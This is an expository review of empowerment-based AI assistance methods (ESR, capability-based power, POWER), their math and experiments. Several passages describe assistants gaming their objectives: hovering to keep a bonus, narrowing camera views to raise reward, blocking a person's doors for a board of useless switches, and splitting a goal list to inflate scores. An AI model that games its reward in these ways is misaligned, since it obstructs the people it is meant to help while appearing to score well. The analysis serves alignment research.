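The program takes a batch of recorded situations, each with a state that really followed it some time later. One network, φ, turns a situation into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for a future state. The program scores each pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training increases

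Σᵢ log ( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ) )

where xᵢ stands for situation i and yⱼ for future j. The fraction is the probability that the program gives to the right match. If the right future out of four scores 3 and the others score 0, this probability is 87%. A second term does the same in the other direction, matching each future to its situation.

To do well, the program has to give a future a high score when it is more likely after this situation than it is in general. After ideal training, each score is the logarithm of exactly that ratio, apart from a constant. ESR runs the exercise twice. In the first version the situation includes the state, the assistant's action and the person's action, and in the second it leaves out the person's action:

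φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) · ψ(g) = log ( P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g) ) − log C₁

φ′(s, aᴿ) · ψ(g) = log ( P(g | s, aᴿ) / P(g) ) − log C₂

Here g is a future state, and P(g) is how common it is overall. Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(g) and leaves

log ( P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g | s, aᴿ) ) + log(C₂ / C₁)

which is the quantity inside the mutual information, plus a constant. The assistant receives this difference as its reward.

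For the person who slips one time in ten, suppose that the kitchen and the office each make up 5% of all recorded futures. From where she stands now, each is 50% likely. She steps left, which makes the kitchen 90% likely and the office 10%. Leaving out the constants, the scores in bits are:

| Future state | Score with her action | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 4.17 | 3.32 | 0.85 |
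| Office | 1.00 | 3.32 | −2.32 |

She ends up in the kitchen nine times in ten, so the average reward is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, which is exactly the information her actions carry about the future. If boxes kept her where she was, her action would make no difference to the future and the reward would be zero.

ESR then alternates between training the networks on recorded behaviour and training the assistant's policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The "successor" in ESR's name refers to representing a situation by the states that tend to follow it.

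ESR's developers argue that the constants don't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true if the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. If it ends when the person reaches her goal, a positive constant rewards the assistant for every step it delays her, much as the empowerment bonus rewarded the Lunar Lander copilot for hovering.

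Song and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure how much influence language-model agents have over their surroundings, though their matching exercise runs in only one direction. They note that the leftover terms can also vary with the situation and the action, and needn't cancel when each batch contains a limited number of wrong answers. Even so, in three small gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate the influence directly, the two sets of estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. This is good evidence that the method can identify which situations give an agent more influence, at least where there are few enough states to check.

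### More blocks in the grid

ESR's developers first tested it on Du and colleagues' block-moving task, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On a five-by-five grid, a person and two blocks can be arranged in 6,900 ways. With ten blocks, there are about 49 million arrangements.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE (Du and colleagues' method) earned similar final rewards, but ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. A goal-inference method and a reward-inference method failed on all but the easiest version, even though the goal-inference method had a model of how the world worked. The averages for this task come from 20 training runs.

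ESR did worse when the researchers trained its networks without the assistant's own action, especially with many blocks. They suggest that including the action removes noise, which makes sense because the assistant's next move also affects where the person can go. ESR also did far worse when the assistant took whichever action gave the highest immediate reward than when it looked ahead with a discount factor of 0.9. Freeing a person often takes several moves, and the first may not give them any more influence.

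They also tried to make the reward less noisy. The ordinary reward depends on one randomly chosen future state. By assuming that ψ follows a bell-shaped distribution, they could average over all future states in a single formula. This version worked less well, apparently because the assumption is too strict for the networks.

### A shared kitchen

The main test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant controlled one cook, and a program trained to imitate human players controlled the other. The scores are the rewards the pair earned in three kitchen layouts.

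| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR came first in every layout and beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In the Coordination Ring, it learned to wait for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling that pot would presumably have produced a meal sooner, but following the other cook's lead gave that cook's choice of pot more influence.

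Random assistance is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds, because a cook that moves at random will sometimes get out of its partner's way. An assistant that scores below random is probably obstructing its partner. AvE scored only 5.1 in the Cramped Room, so its assistance did far more harm than random movement.

The reward-inference method also did worse than random in the Cramped Room, but was about level with random in the other two layouts. It uses IQ-Learn to recover a reward from a learned Q-function. With a score of 39.2, this version of inverse reinforcement learning produced a bad assistant in this kitchen, but that is weak evidence against inferring goals in general. The method infers a single reward, whereas the assistant in an assistance game keeps a belief over many, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* doesn't compare ESR with such an assistant. Overcooked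 is also an odd place to test the inference of hidden goals, since both cooks always want to serve food and any designer could write that goal down. The comparison also lacks an assistant trained on the game's real score, which would have shown how much room for improvement was left above 91.3.

The kitchens are also less high-dimensional than "image-based" suggests. The Cramped Room is a grid of only five by four squares. The networks receive it as a stack of layers, each of which marks something about the squares. Each cook's latest action adds six more layers, one for every possible action. This gives a neural network hundreds of inputs, far too many for a table of probabilities, but the layers already distinguish the onions from the pots. A household robot with a camera would have to tell objects apart itself, despite shadows, odd angles and objects blocking one another. ESR clearly works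 with larger state spaces than AvE could manage, but the experiments don't show whether it would work with a camera.

### What ESR needs

All of these experiments used a program in place of a person, so nobody knows how well ESR helps real people. ESR learns by trial and error, and each training run took five to ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. A real person would have to put up with the assistant's early mistakes and might change their habits in response.

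The assistant must also see what the person does at every step. In Overcooked each move is one of six, but when somebody tidies a desk it is much less clear what counts as one action. Franzmeyer and colleagues' method does not require the assistant to see the person's actions.

ESR also assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state. Its developers warn that an assistant able to restrict its observations might learn to do so to earn more reward. For example, a robot could point its camera at the person's hands, where her actions always have a visible effect, and away from the room she is trying to change.

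There is also a limit on how much mutual information anyone can confirm from a sample, whatever method they use. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider procedures that report a lower bound and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution is. They prove that, given N samples, such a procedure will almost always report at most

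2 ln N + 5

in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. A million samples can therefore confirm no more than about 47 bits. Confirming 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox. If 1,000 sampled states are all different, there could be just a few million possible states, which is enough to make repeats unlikely, or any larger number. No procedure can tell these cases apart, so a cautious estimate has to be the smaller number.

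This limit affects potential empowerment over long horizons much more than it affects ESR. A sequence of 100 six-way choices can carry up to 258 bits, which would be infeasible to confirm. ESR never measures more than one choice at a time, and a single six-way choice carries at most 2.58 bits. The theorem also applies only to estimates with guarantees, so an estimate without one may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose a method for estimating large values without a guarantee.

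ESR has a different numerical problem. It subtracts two scores that may both be large to find a difference that is usually small. If a future image is a billion times more likely after this situation than in general, both scores will be around 30 bits, and a 3% error in either one is larger than the kitchen's 0.85 bits in the example above.

### Later methods

Most later work on assistance keeps effective empowerment but estimates it differently. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* goes back to simulating many possible futures, which is practical because its experiments use small grids. For their programming assistant, Ellis and colleagues use only an upper limit on the mutual information, which is how unpredictable the person's next piece of text is to a language model. The assistant can learn this from existing text without trial and error. But unpredictable choices aren't always influential,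 and someone who picked variable names at random would still score well.

Estimating the maximum in large continuous spaces has proved harder. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, from October 2026, reports finding no earlier method that could maximise potential empowerment in such spaces at scale. In the same month, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, presented a method for estimating potential empowerment from recordings alone. They argue that the influence an agent has under its current policy can be a very poor guide to the most it could have.

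The method trains 50 behaviours, called skills, to make the future states they lead to as easy to tell apart as possible. The recordings don't show anyone following these skills, so the method learns from single recorded steps. This works because the futures a skill leads to from one state depend on the futures it leads to from the next. The method then estimates how much information the choice of skill carries about the future. This amount can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits.

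The results look sensible. For a simulated ant playing football, the estimate rises as the ant approaches the ball and drops when the ant kicks it away. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, the estimate drops sharply at the teleporter entrances. Garg and colleagues also adapted four earlier kinds of estimator to work from recordings. One gave almost every position the highest possible value, one was noisy and showed only the broad pattern, one failed, and one produced values with almost no upper limit.

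They also noticed that rewarding an agent for being in high-empowerment states can discourage it from leaving them, which is why the Lunar Lander copilot stayed in the air. They solve this by rewarding each step according to the highest empowerment reached anywhere on the same trajectory, before or after that step, so the agent loses no reward by moving on. An assistant might be able to use the same method.

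Learning from recordings would remove one of ESR's main drawbacks, but nobody has yet shown that this method works for assistance. Garg and colleagues tested it only on agents acting alone. An assistant would need recordings that show what a person can do with its help, and these may not exist before it has helped anyone. Garg and colleagues also had to judge the accuracy of their estimates by eye, because they had no exact values to compare them with in environments of this size.

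## Does more control get people more of what they want?

The Lunar Lander copilot that hovered kept the player's options open but stopped her from landing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives an everyday example of this conflict. A family that has a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to have children. The paper nevertheless includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, more influence guarantees people more reward on average. ESR's developers believe this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

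### The guarantee

The theorem concerns effective empowerment, added up over time:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.718, β is how strongly she favours better actions, and effective empowerment is in nats, the natural units of the previous section. Rearranging gives a floor under her reward:

average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

If effective empowerment is 0.05 nats, the floor is 0.61 out of a maximum of 1 when β is 1, and 0.06 when β is 10.

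The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and takes account of how the assistant behaves. It also assumes that she can reach every state, and that the discount factor γ is close to 1, so that both her reward and her influence stretch over a very long future. Finally, it assumes that her reward is equally likely to be any division of one unit of value among all the states. Her discounted total is then between 0 and 1. (The printed formula also subtracts a constant from the reward in every state, which would push the total towards minus infinity as γ approaches 1. The proof needs a total between 0 and 1, so this is probably a slip.)

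### Checking the proof

The proof connects influence to reward through the information that her actions give away about what she wants. It starts in the distant future. If nothing she does has permanent effects, a state far enough ahead no longer depends on which action she takes now. It does depend on what she wants, because that determines where she spends her time. Her action can therefore tell an observer about the distant future only by telling him about her reward, so

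information about the distant future ≤ information about her reward

This is the whistling problem from the previous section again. In the limit, what the proof calls influence is only the power to predict.

The step is sound if no move is permanent, but the written assumption doesn't ensure that. It requires only that she can reach every state from where she starts, so it allows moves she can't undo. Suppose she can enter the kitchen or the office and must then stay there forever. Her first step determines every later state, so her effective empowerment is close to 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, even if she chooses almost at random. With β = 1, the theorem would imply that her average reward is at least 2.26, but the most she can get is 1.

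The next step is that if the values of her options all lie between 0 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational choice among them reveals at most (β/e)² nats about her reward. This bound is correct. It is 0.14 nats for β = 1 and 13.5 nats for β = 10, which is more than any choice among 700,000 options could reveal.

The proof then replaces (β/e)² with (β/e × average reward)². Her average reward is at most 1, so this makes the limit stricter, and the proof gives no good reason for doing so. Suppose she chooses once between two doors, one worth 1 to her and the other 0, and an observer initially thinks each door is equally likely to be the better one. With β = 1, she picks the better door 73% of the time, and her choice reveals 0.111 nats about which door is better, more than the 0.072 the stricter limit would allow.

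The theorem holds if we assume that she can always get from any state to any other, but it is then of little use. Her whole future is worth at most 1, so the longer the future, the less each step matters, and the less carefully a person with a fixed β chooses each one. Suppose she can move freely between the kitchen and the office, with γ = 0.99 and β = 10. Even if she values only the kitchen, spending one step there changes her total by only about 0.01, so she chooses it 52% of the time. Her effective empowerment is about 0.005 nats.

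| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Floor given by the theorem | 0.02 |
| She tosses a coin at every step | 0.50 |
| She follows her Boltzmann-rational policy | 0.51 |
| She always goes to the room she prefers | 0.75 |

As γ approaches 1, her effective empowerment shrinks towards zero, and so does the floor. The theorem still holds, but it would also hold for an assistant that did nothing.

### What a better proof would give

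Someone may yet find a sounder proof of a similar result, but it would still concern an average over all the rewards a person might have. An assistant can do well on that average by serving nine possible wants perfectly and ruling out the tenth, even though a person with the tenth want would get nothing.

A higher floor also needn't mean a higher reward. With β = 10, raising effective empowerment from 0.05 to 0.2 nats would raise the floor from 0.06 to 0.12, but her actual reward could fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The guarantee also gets weaker as β increases, meaning as she gets better at pursuing what she wants. This is because the theorem derives the floor from how much her actions reveal about what she wants. Someone who acts almost at random reveals much only when a lot is at stake, while someone who chooses carefully reveals much even when the stakes are small.

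The assumption about rewards causes the most trouble in large state spaces. If she divides one unit of value at random among n states, her favourite state gets on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

The average reward of a person's favourite state is 0.75 with two states, 0.52 with four, 0.05 with a hundred and 0.0075 with a thousand. She can't do better than stay in that state forever, so an average reward of 0.61 is impossible in any world with more than three states.

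A house with ten lamps, each on or off, has 1,024 states, and the kitchen lamp is on in half of them. If every division of value among the states is equally likely, those 512 states nearly always get between 47% and 53% of the value, so she hardly cares whether the kitchen lamp is on. With twenty lamps, the range narrows to between 49.9% and 50.1%. In a large state space, this seemingly neutral assumption is close to assuming that she wants nothing in particular.

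The ESR paper mentions that the argument can work for other reward distributions if the objective includes a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. To write that correction, a designer would have to know what people tend to want.

A simpler guarantee does hold, and it uses potential empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove a result that amounts to

average chance of success ≥ 2^empowerment / N

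for a person who makes one choice with N possible outcomes, when each outcome is a possible goal and she always picks the action most likely to reach hers. In the hallway with a clear path, empowerment is 1 bit and the guarantee is 2/2, or 100%. If she slips to the other side one time in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits and the guarantee is 72%, against a true figure of 90%. The guarantee fails for people who make mistakes. Someone who ignores her goal and picks a side at random still has 1 bit of empowerment on the clear path, but she succeeds half the time.

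This result shares an assumption with ESR's theorem. Both treat every outcome as something the person might want, with none more likely than another.

### A chain that runs the other way

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop that assumption. They start with a list of N candidate goals, which may be far shorter than the list of states, and ask how three quantities are related. Attainment is how likely she would be to achieve each goal if she pursued it. Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal and the resulting sequence of states, or how much somebody who watched the whole episode would learn about which goal she had. Empowerment is again the potential kind, measured over the whole sequence of states. They prove that

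floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actions ≤ empowerment

The floor requires that the goals are equally likely and that no sequence of states fulfils two of them. An observer can then guess her goal by looking at which one she achieved. Suppose there are four goals and she achieves whichever she pursues 90% of the time. The observer's guess is right at least that often, and Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain we can be about something we usually guess correctly, puts goal revelation at no less than

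log₂ 4 − H(0.1) − 0.1 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.37 bits

If she always succeeds, it must be the full 2 bits. If she succeeds only 25% of the time, the observer does no better than chance, and the minimum is zero.

The middle link holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The proof measures this effect with directed information, which counts only the influence of each action on later states. Ordinary mutual information would also count her reactions to what she sees. For example, if she nods whenever a tossed coin lands on her favourite side, the coin and the nod together reveal her favourite, although her preference had no effect on the coin. The last link holds because empowerment is a maximum over all policies, and hers is one of them.

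So people who can attain their goals must have a certain amount of empowerment. An assistant that maximises empowerment relies on the reverse, that more empowerment helps people attain more of their goals, and this fails at two steps.

### Nine useless bits

In the first failure, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms, one of which is her goal. The hub also has a board with seven switches that nobody cares about. She has three steps, and the robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond to her.

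| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching her room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 | 0% |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

With the switches working, she can flip any one of the seven switches or wait at each of three steps. She has 8 options per step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the doors working, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step and then stay there, or never enter any. There are 13 possible sequences, and log₂ 13 is about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore blocks all four doors and gives her the board of switches.

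The result also holds under Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, which uses only the final state rather than the whole sequence. The board has 64 possible final settings and the doors lead to five possible positions, so the board still scores higher, with 6 bits to the doors' 2.32. The result also holds with fewer than seven switches. When whole sequences are counted over three steps, two switches already give 4.75 bits.

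She could try to use the switches to signal her goal. This could raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, and an assistant that maximises empowerment would have no reason to read the message.

### Swapped controls

The second failure concerns goal revelation. Suppose a person steers a powered wheelchair to the kitchen or the office. 90% of the time it takes her where she steers, and otherwise it breaks down in the hallway. An observer learns her goal whenever the chair arrives, so her trips reveal 0.9 bits about it. Now suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that steering left takes her right. If she keeps steering as before, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but her success rate falls from 90% to zero.

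Swapping the wires doesn't change her empowerment either, since she has as many distinguishable options as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure that ignores which goal goes with which outcome can guarantee any success. An assistant that maximises such a measure wouldn't score higher by putting the wires back.

In real life she would probably notice after a trip or two, start steering the other way, and get back to 90%, but the proof assumes her behaviour stays fixed. That assumption is unrealistic with two directions, but with a hundred unlabelled controls she might never work out the pattern. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already noticed in 2022 that shuffling an interface's keys doesn't change how much information commands carry about next states. They added a term to the objective that would make the shuffled version score worse if, as they assumed, people give noisier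 commands through unintuitive interfaces.

Goals in real life also overlap, since somebody can want both tea and a warm kitchen. For this case, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor on goal revelation, which a company could calculate from its records. The calculation uses the share of sessions in which users achieved their goal and the average number of candidate goals a session fulfils, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. With 100 candidate goals, an 80% success rate and an average of two goals fulfilled per session, the floor is 3.8 bits out of a possible 6.6. They propose it for monitoring and warn against training on it. But a company that can measure the success rate already knows how often its users get what they want, which seems the more useful number.

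### How often do the measures disagree?

Both failures come from environments built to produce them, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses once among eight actions, and each action leads to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The five outcomes are also the five possible goals, and she always picks the action most likely to achieve hers. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and the lower bound set by attainment was 0.274 bits.

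| Measures compared | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Agree on the best of 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the attainment floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the attainment floor | 0.58 | – |

The paper's comparison of 57.8% to a coin flip is too harsh, because two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small, and the state with the most goal revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

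The last row is most relevant to whether control gets people what they want, because in this simulation the floor rises and falls with the person's average chance of success. A τ of 0.58 means that, of two states picked from the same environment, the one with more empowerment also gives the person the better chance about 79% of the time, which makes empowerment a fairly good guide for an assistant.

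The agreement between empowerment and goal revelation weakens as the environments grow. Their rank correlation is 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation leaves out both kinds of failure, because every outcome is somebody's goal and nobody has swapped the controls, so the measures diverge here for milder reasons. Noisy outcomes account for most of the remaining uncertainty about her goal. In a third of the states, two goals also call for the same action, so nobody could tell them apart by watching her.

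### Influence can grow faster than goals

Like the dust in the first section, the switches show how a high-dimensional world can mislead an assistant that maximises empowerment. To tell four goals apart takes 2 bits, however large the world is. The board's empowerment is

steps × log₂(switches + 1)

which rises with every added switch and every added step. Over 100 steps, the seven switches offer 300 bits and the four doors 8.6. A longer horizon, which ESR's theorem needs for its guarantee, makes the preference for the board stronger.

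How much this matters depends on how detailed people's goals are compared with the world around them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are few and coarse, which seems right for someone who wants a clean room. It is less true of the people in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, who cared about every block. If almost everything a person can change is something she might want to change, extra influence is mostly useful to her.

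### Counting only the influence people use

ESR's developers reply to the switchboard objection that effective empowerment "empowers the human to reach the desired states, not all states". Switches that the person never touches add nothing to the score.

The reply works for only some people. The table shows how many bits of information a single action gives about the next state when the four rooms are equally likely to be her goal.

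| Person | Doors respond | Switches respond |
|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment, whatever she does | 2.32 | 3 |
| Always tries the door she wants | 2 | 0 |
| Tries her door, but flips switches at random if the doors are blocked | 2 | 2.81 |
| Always tries the door she wants, and the state shows which one | 0 | 0 |

ESR is designed with the person in the second row in mind. For her, effective empowerment correctly gives the doors the higher score. The person in the third row is bored or frustrated, and she produces plenty of information, like someone jabbing at the buttons of a stuck lift. An assistant that learns by trial and error could discover that blocking her doors raises its score.

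The last row shows the opposite problem. Suppose she is carrying an empty kettle, so anyone can see that she is going to the kitchen. Her action is certain before she takes it, which makes the upper limit that Ellis and colleagues use zero. The score is zero whether or not the doors open, so the assistant has no reason to open them for the person whose goal is most obvious.

A person's goal may not be visible in the state at first, but it can become visible as she acts. In the hallway with the kitchen at one end and the office at the other, suppose she starts in the middle and never turns back. Her first step carries 1 bit about where she will be later. After that, her position already shows where she is going, so her remaining steps carry no more information. If the kitchen door is stuck and she wants the kitchen, she will end up standing outside it instead of inside, but her first step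 predicts this just as well. Her effective empowerment is therefore the same whether the door is stuck or open. An assistant that maximises potential empowerment would at least open the door, because the kitchen is one more place she could be.

Real people waver, which gives effective empowerment something to measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the information from a person's actions splits into two parts:

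information from her actions = goal revelation + influence unrelated to her goal

The second part comes from randomness in how she acts, such as exploring, hesitating or making mistakes. It disappears if she pursues each goal in a fixed way. They observe that pursuing a goal is the opposite of maximising this kind of information, because it tends to remove the randomness that the information requires.

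In Overcooked, both cooks always want to serve food, so there was no hidden goal to reveal, and all the influence ESR added must have belonged to the second part. ESR still beat a random assistant, perhaps because the partner had passing intentions, such as which pot to fill next, and ESR helped with those. If we count such intentions as goals, much of the influence moves into the first part and the result is less surprising. The simulated partner had also learned from human players, who seldom flip switches for the sake of it, and a kitchen contains few things a cook can change without affecting the meal.

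## Can an assistant plan for possible goals without inferring the actual one?

An assistant that counts bits can prefer a board of switches to four working doors because its formula doesn't include what a person might want. Heitzig and Potham include possible goals in the formula without inferring which one she has. Their assistant takes a list of goals she might have, estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she tried, and combines the estimates into a single score, her capability-based power. The idea comes from the capability approach in economics, in which Amartya Sen judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

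### Scoring one goal at a time

A goal in this scheme is a set of states, such as all those in which she is in the kitchen. Her capability C for a goal g is 1 in any state where the goal holds, and 0 if the episode has ended without it. In every other state s it is

C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(s′, g) ]

where s′ is the next state. The average takes in chance, the robot's behaviour, and what she would do if g were her goal. If the kitchen is two steps away, γ is 0.9, and she has an 80% chance of getting through, her capability is 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65. Her power in state s is then

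I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. The table applies this to the hallway, with the kitchen and the office as the only goals and no discounting. It includes an exponent of 1 for comparison.

| Circumstances | Success if she wants the kitchen | Success if she wants the office | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
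|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear path, but she slips one time in ten | 90% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Robot always carries her to the kitchen | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot carries her to the kitchen nine times in ten, otherwise to the office | 90% | 10% | 0 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Robot carries her to a room it picks by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
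| Clear path, but left takes her right and she never adjusts | 0% | 0% | −∞ | −∞ | 1 |

The last row shows what the measure gains over empowerment, which can't detect swapped controls. (Heitzig and Potham avoid negative scores by requiring every state, including the one she is in, to satisfy some goal on the list. The table leaves this out.)

The two rows above it show what the exponent does. With an exponent of 1, chances of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same total as 0.5 and 0.5. With an exponent of 2, the totals are 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the more predictable robot has the higher total even though she has no control in either case.

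### Where the exponent comes from

Heitzig and Potham (2025) simply chose an exponent above 1 in an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They argued that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different outcomes between them, she can reach each with probability one half. With an exponent of 1, these four probabilities add up to 2, the same as for two certain outcomes. With an exponent of 2, each probability is squared and the total falls to 1, while the total for two certain outcomes is still 2.

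Their 2026 paper derives the formula from axioms. Four of them lead to a sum over goals: the goals' labels don't matter, a better chance at any goal raises the score, a goal equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state scores higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Each term must then be a power of C, because delaying every goal equally is required never to change a ranking. The logarithm comes from requiring that the combined score of two independent situations be the sum of their separate scores.

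The exponent exceeds 1 because of a further axiom, under which moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power. This axiom is harder to accept. For example, a person might have any one of three goals, with a 40% chance of achieving whichever it is. With an exponent of 2, the assistant would rather give her an 80% chance at one goal and no chance at the others, since 0.8² = 0.64 is more than 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. If the three goals are equally likely, this lowers her average chance of success from 40% to 27%.

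Heitzig and Potham justify setting the exponent ζ to exactly 2 by symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k goals has log₂ k bits. If each goal instead comes about with probability 1/k whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ is 2. This symmetry is a weak reason to give up a third of somebody's chances. An exponent of 1.1 would still favour the predictable robot over the coin toss, and would keep the three 40% chances. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow an exponent of exactly 1 and note that small exponents favour a breadth of moderate capabilities.

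### Sharing power between people

The formula for combining several people's power has the opposite tendency. It favours inequality among one person's possible goals, but equality among people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum runs over people, I is each person's power, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the assistant avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, P is 1 if two people have 2 bits of power each, but only 0.68 if one has 1 bit and the other has 3.

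This protects a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so P is 0. If one loses that bit, P stays below 0 however much power the other gains. The protection weakens with more people. With three people and ξ = 1, the assistant may take one person's last bit if the other two each go from two options to more than four. Heitzig and Potham prove that a larger ξ extends the protection, so with ξ = 2, even gains by three other people can't make up for the loss.

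Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, and favour steady power over power that varies. The assistant then chooses better actions more often, but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this softer rule because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximising it fully might push those aspects to bad extremes.

### An older average over goals

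Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, in order to study whether artificial agents would seek it for themselves. Their measure, POWER, averages over randomly drawn reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would earn from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 in a dead end. It is 2/3 where the agent can settle in either of two states, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

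With an exponent of 1 and a person who always acts optimally, capability-based power measures much the same thing as POWER. But real people don't act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by the POWER measure, you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Heitzig and Potham include a model of imperfect people from the start.

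POWER also depends on which rewards the designer considers. If only a dead end ever carries a reward, the dead end has the most POWER. If every state has an independent random reward and the horizon is long, the board of seven switches, with its 128 settings, has a POWER of 128/129, or 0.99, while the four doors and the hub have 5/6, or 0.83. Averaging over goals therefore doesn't solve the problem of the switches unless the average leaves out goals that nobody has.

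Other researchers have used such averages to limit the harm an agent does while it pursues its own task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent extra reward for being able to carry out tasks it might receive later, and treats every possible goal state as equally likely.

*Be Considerate* (2021) adds other people's prospects to the agent's reward, averaged over a finite set of value functions those people might have. A later version, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), warns that such an agent may avoid finishing to delay a penalty.

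### What the designer has to supply

Capability-based power and assistance games both need a list of goals, a model of how people act when they have each goal, and a model of the world. With one person and an exponent of 1, the two approaches also start with equivalent objectives, because the sum over N goals is N times the person's average chance of success when all N are equally likely.

After she takes three steps to the left, towards the kitchen, a robot that infers goals is nearly certain that she wants to go there. But Heitzig and Potham's robot still gives both rooms equal weight, because her goal might change at any time. If it can clear only one doorway, it would have reason to choose the kitchen's only because the kitchen is now closer and discounting favours closer goals.

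A list of goals people might have is easier to obtain than one person's actual goal. Heitzig and Potham expect to derive such a list from the general knowledge in large language models, which would require statistics about people but no data about the person being helped. But a long list can be hard to use. If the parts of a task are independent, the additivity axiom lets the assistant score each part separately. Otherwise it can sample goals at random, as their 2025 learning algorithm does. If a game has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and the person could finish a million of them, a random sample would almost certainly contain none of those million.

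Even an assistant that calculates perfectly might not help a builder much. If it gives every possible house equal weight, it can level the ground, but it has no more reason to fetch oak than stone, even after the builder has placed ten oak blocks.

The model of how people act is no easier to obtain here than for goal inference, but mistakes in it have a different effect. The assistant may overestimate what a person can do and leave her with controls she can't use, rather than guess the wrong goal. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of people or of the world.

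### Gaming the list

An assistant can raise its score without helping anyone if the list divides some goals more finely than others. Suppose the list has one entry for the kitchen but ten for the office, one for each desk. Opening the office scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while opening the kitchen scores zero. This can happen by accident, since a list drawn from written text might describe office work in much more detail than cooking. But an assistant that could influence its own list would have an incentive to split up whatever goals were easiest to serve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say that a robot can game its choice of goals, and leave the details to a companion paper.

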